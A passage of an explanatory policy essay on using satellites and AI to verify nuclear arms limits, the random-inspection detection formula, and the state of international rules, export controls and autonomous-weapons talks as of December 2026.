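Some of these checks need more detailed images than commercial satellites provide. American B-52 bombers that can carry nuclear weapons have fins that conventional ones lack, but each fin is about 30 centimetres long, a single pixel in a good commercial image. Commercial images of open submarine hatches show round shapes that could be either missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites can capture more detail, but governments are reluctant to publish their images. A state could show commercial images publicly as evidence of cheating.

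Verifying arms limits is an easier task for AI than targeting. The inspected country declares where its forces are, helps satellites see them and can answer questions. A false alarm leads to a query rather than a missile strike. Inspectors also don't need to find every weapon, because a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two large arsenals.

Random checks can be effective against large-scale cheating. Suppose a state has put extra warheads on a share s of its missiles, and the other side chooses n missiles at random to examine. The chance of finding at least one violation is roughly:

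1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With 20 checks, inspectors have an 88% chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads if the state has cheated on 10% of its missiles, but only a 33% chance if it has cheated on 2%. With 100 checks, the chance of detecting cheating on 2% rises to 87%. Morić and Korda note that remote checks disturb a base less than visits do, so a treaty could allow more of them. The calculation assumes that the state cannot remove the extra warheads after learning which missile the inspectors have chosen, and it covers only declared missiles.

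It is debatable how much confidence this would give. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda reasonably take this as evidence that satellites and other intelligence can detect major violations without inspectors. They accept that remote monitoring would at first be less likely than inspections to catch small ones. Smith thought New START's verification was far less effective than that of the original 1991 START treaty, even with inspections. If he is right, a system without inspections would be weaker still, but the current alternative is no agreed monitoring.

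A more serious problem is that forces are easier to attack when they are easier to count. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts to identify new sensors as both a threat to nuclear forces and an opportunity for arms control. It describes Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, in which drones launched from civilian lorries struck five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. A government that has seen this may prefer to keep its bombers under cover. For mobile launchers, Morić and Korda suggest markings that crews can remove before going on patrol. A rival could then not use the markings to track the launchers, but could still study the patterns of their movements.

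Politics is currently the main obstacle. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing New START's central limits after the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on new limits were under way in early December. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), treaties that cut the number of weapons are unlikely to return. Morić and Korda's plan could still work as an informal arrangement, which would not need ratification, but Russia and the United States would have to resume exchanging data and China would have to give up much of its secrecy.

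### Rules in December 2026

No international agreement limits the use of AI to analyse sensor data or to run weapons factories, though several rules and declarations relate to one or the other.

In December 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in the military domain, which affirmed that international law applies to such AI throughout its life cycle. A follow-up in December 2025 called for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026, and a separate resolution that month addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The general resolutions are broad enough to include sensor analysis, but they are recommendations and set no limits.

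Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced voluntary principles that can apply to targeting software but are not legally binding. Saalman counts 58 signatories to the 2023 declaration and 63 countries that endorsed the 2024 one, with China and India in neither group. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

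The talks closest to binding rules are those on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. An expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

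*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, both phrases were gone, after reported Russian objections. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while Løvold, who favours a treaty, sees it as a process that either Russia or the United States can veto. Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has a wider task but no assurance of a result.

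Even a strong treaty of this kind might leave most military AI unrestricted. Jurist cites a UN definition under which autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software such as Maven, which suggests a target for a person to approve, falls outside that definition. So does a satellite network that tracks missile launchers and passes their positions to a headquarters. Such a treaty also could not restrict how an automated factory makes drones, though it could restrict the drones themselves.

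Export controls cover some production equipment as well as weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states founded in 1987, applies its strictest rules to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Under its guidelines, members should also not export the factories that make them. Small attack drones fall far below that threshold. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, covers high-precision machine tools, some advanced sensors and robots designed to work around explosive munitions, but not ordinary assembly robots.

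China belongs to neither group and makes its own robots and machine tools. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions can slow the training of large models but have little effect on image analysis that needs only a few chips.

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list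 takes effect.

Depending on the final list, these rules could restrict foreign sales of software for sensor analysis or factory planning. Like other export controls, they would not limit how the exporting country's armed forces and arms makers use it.
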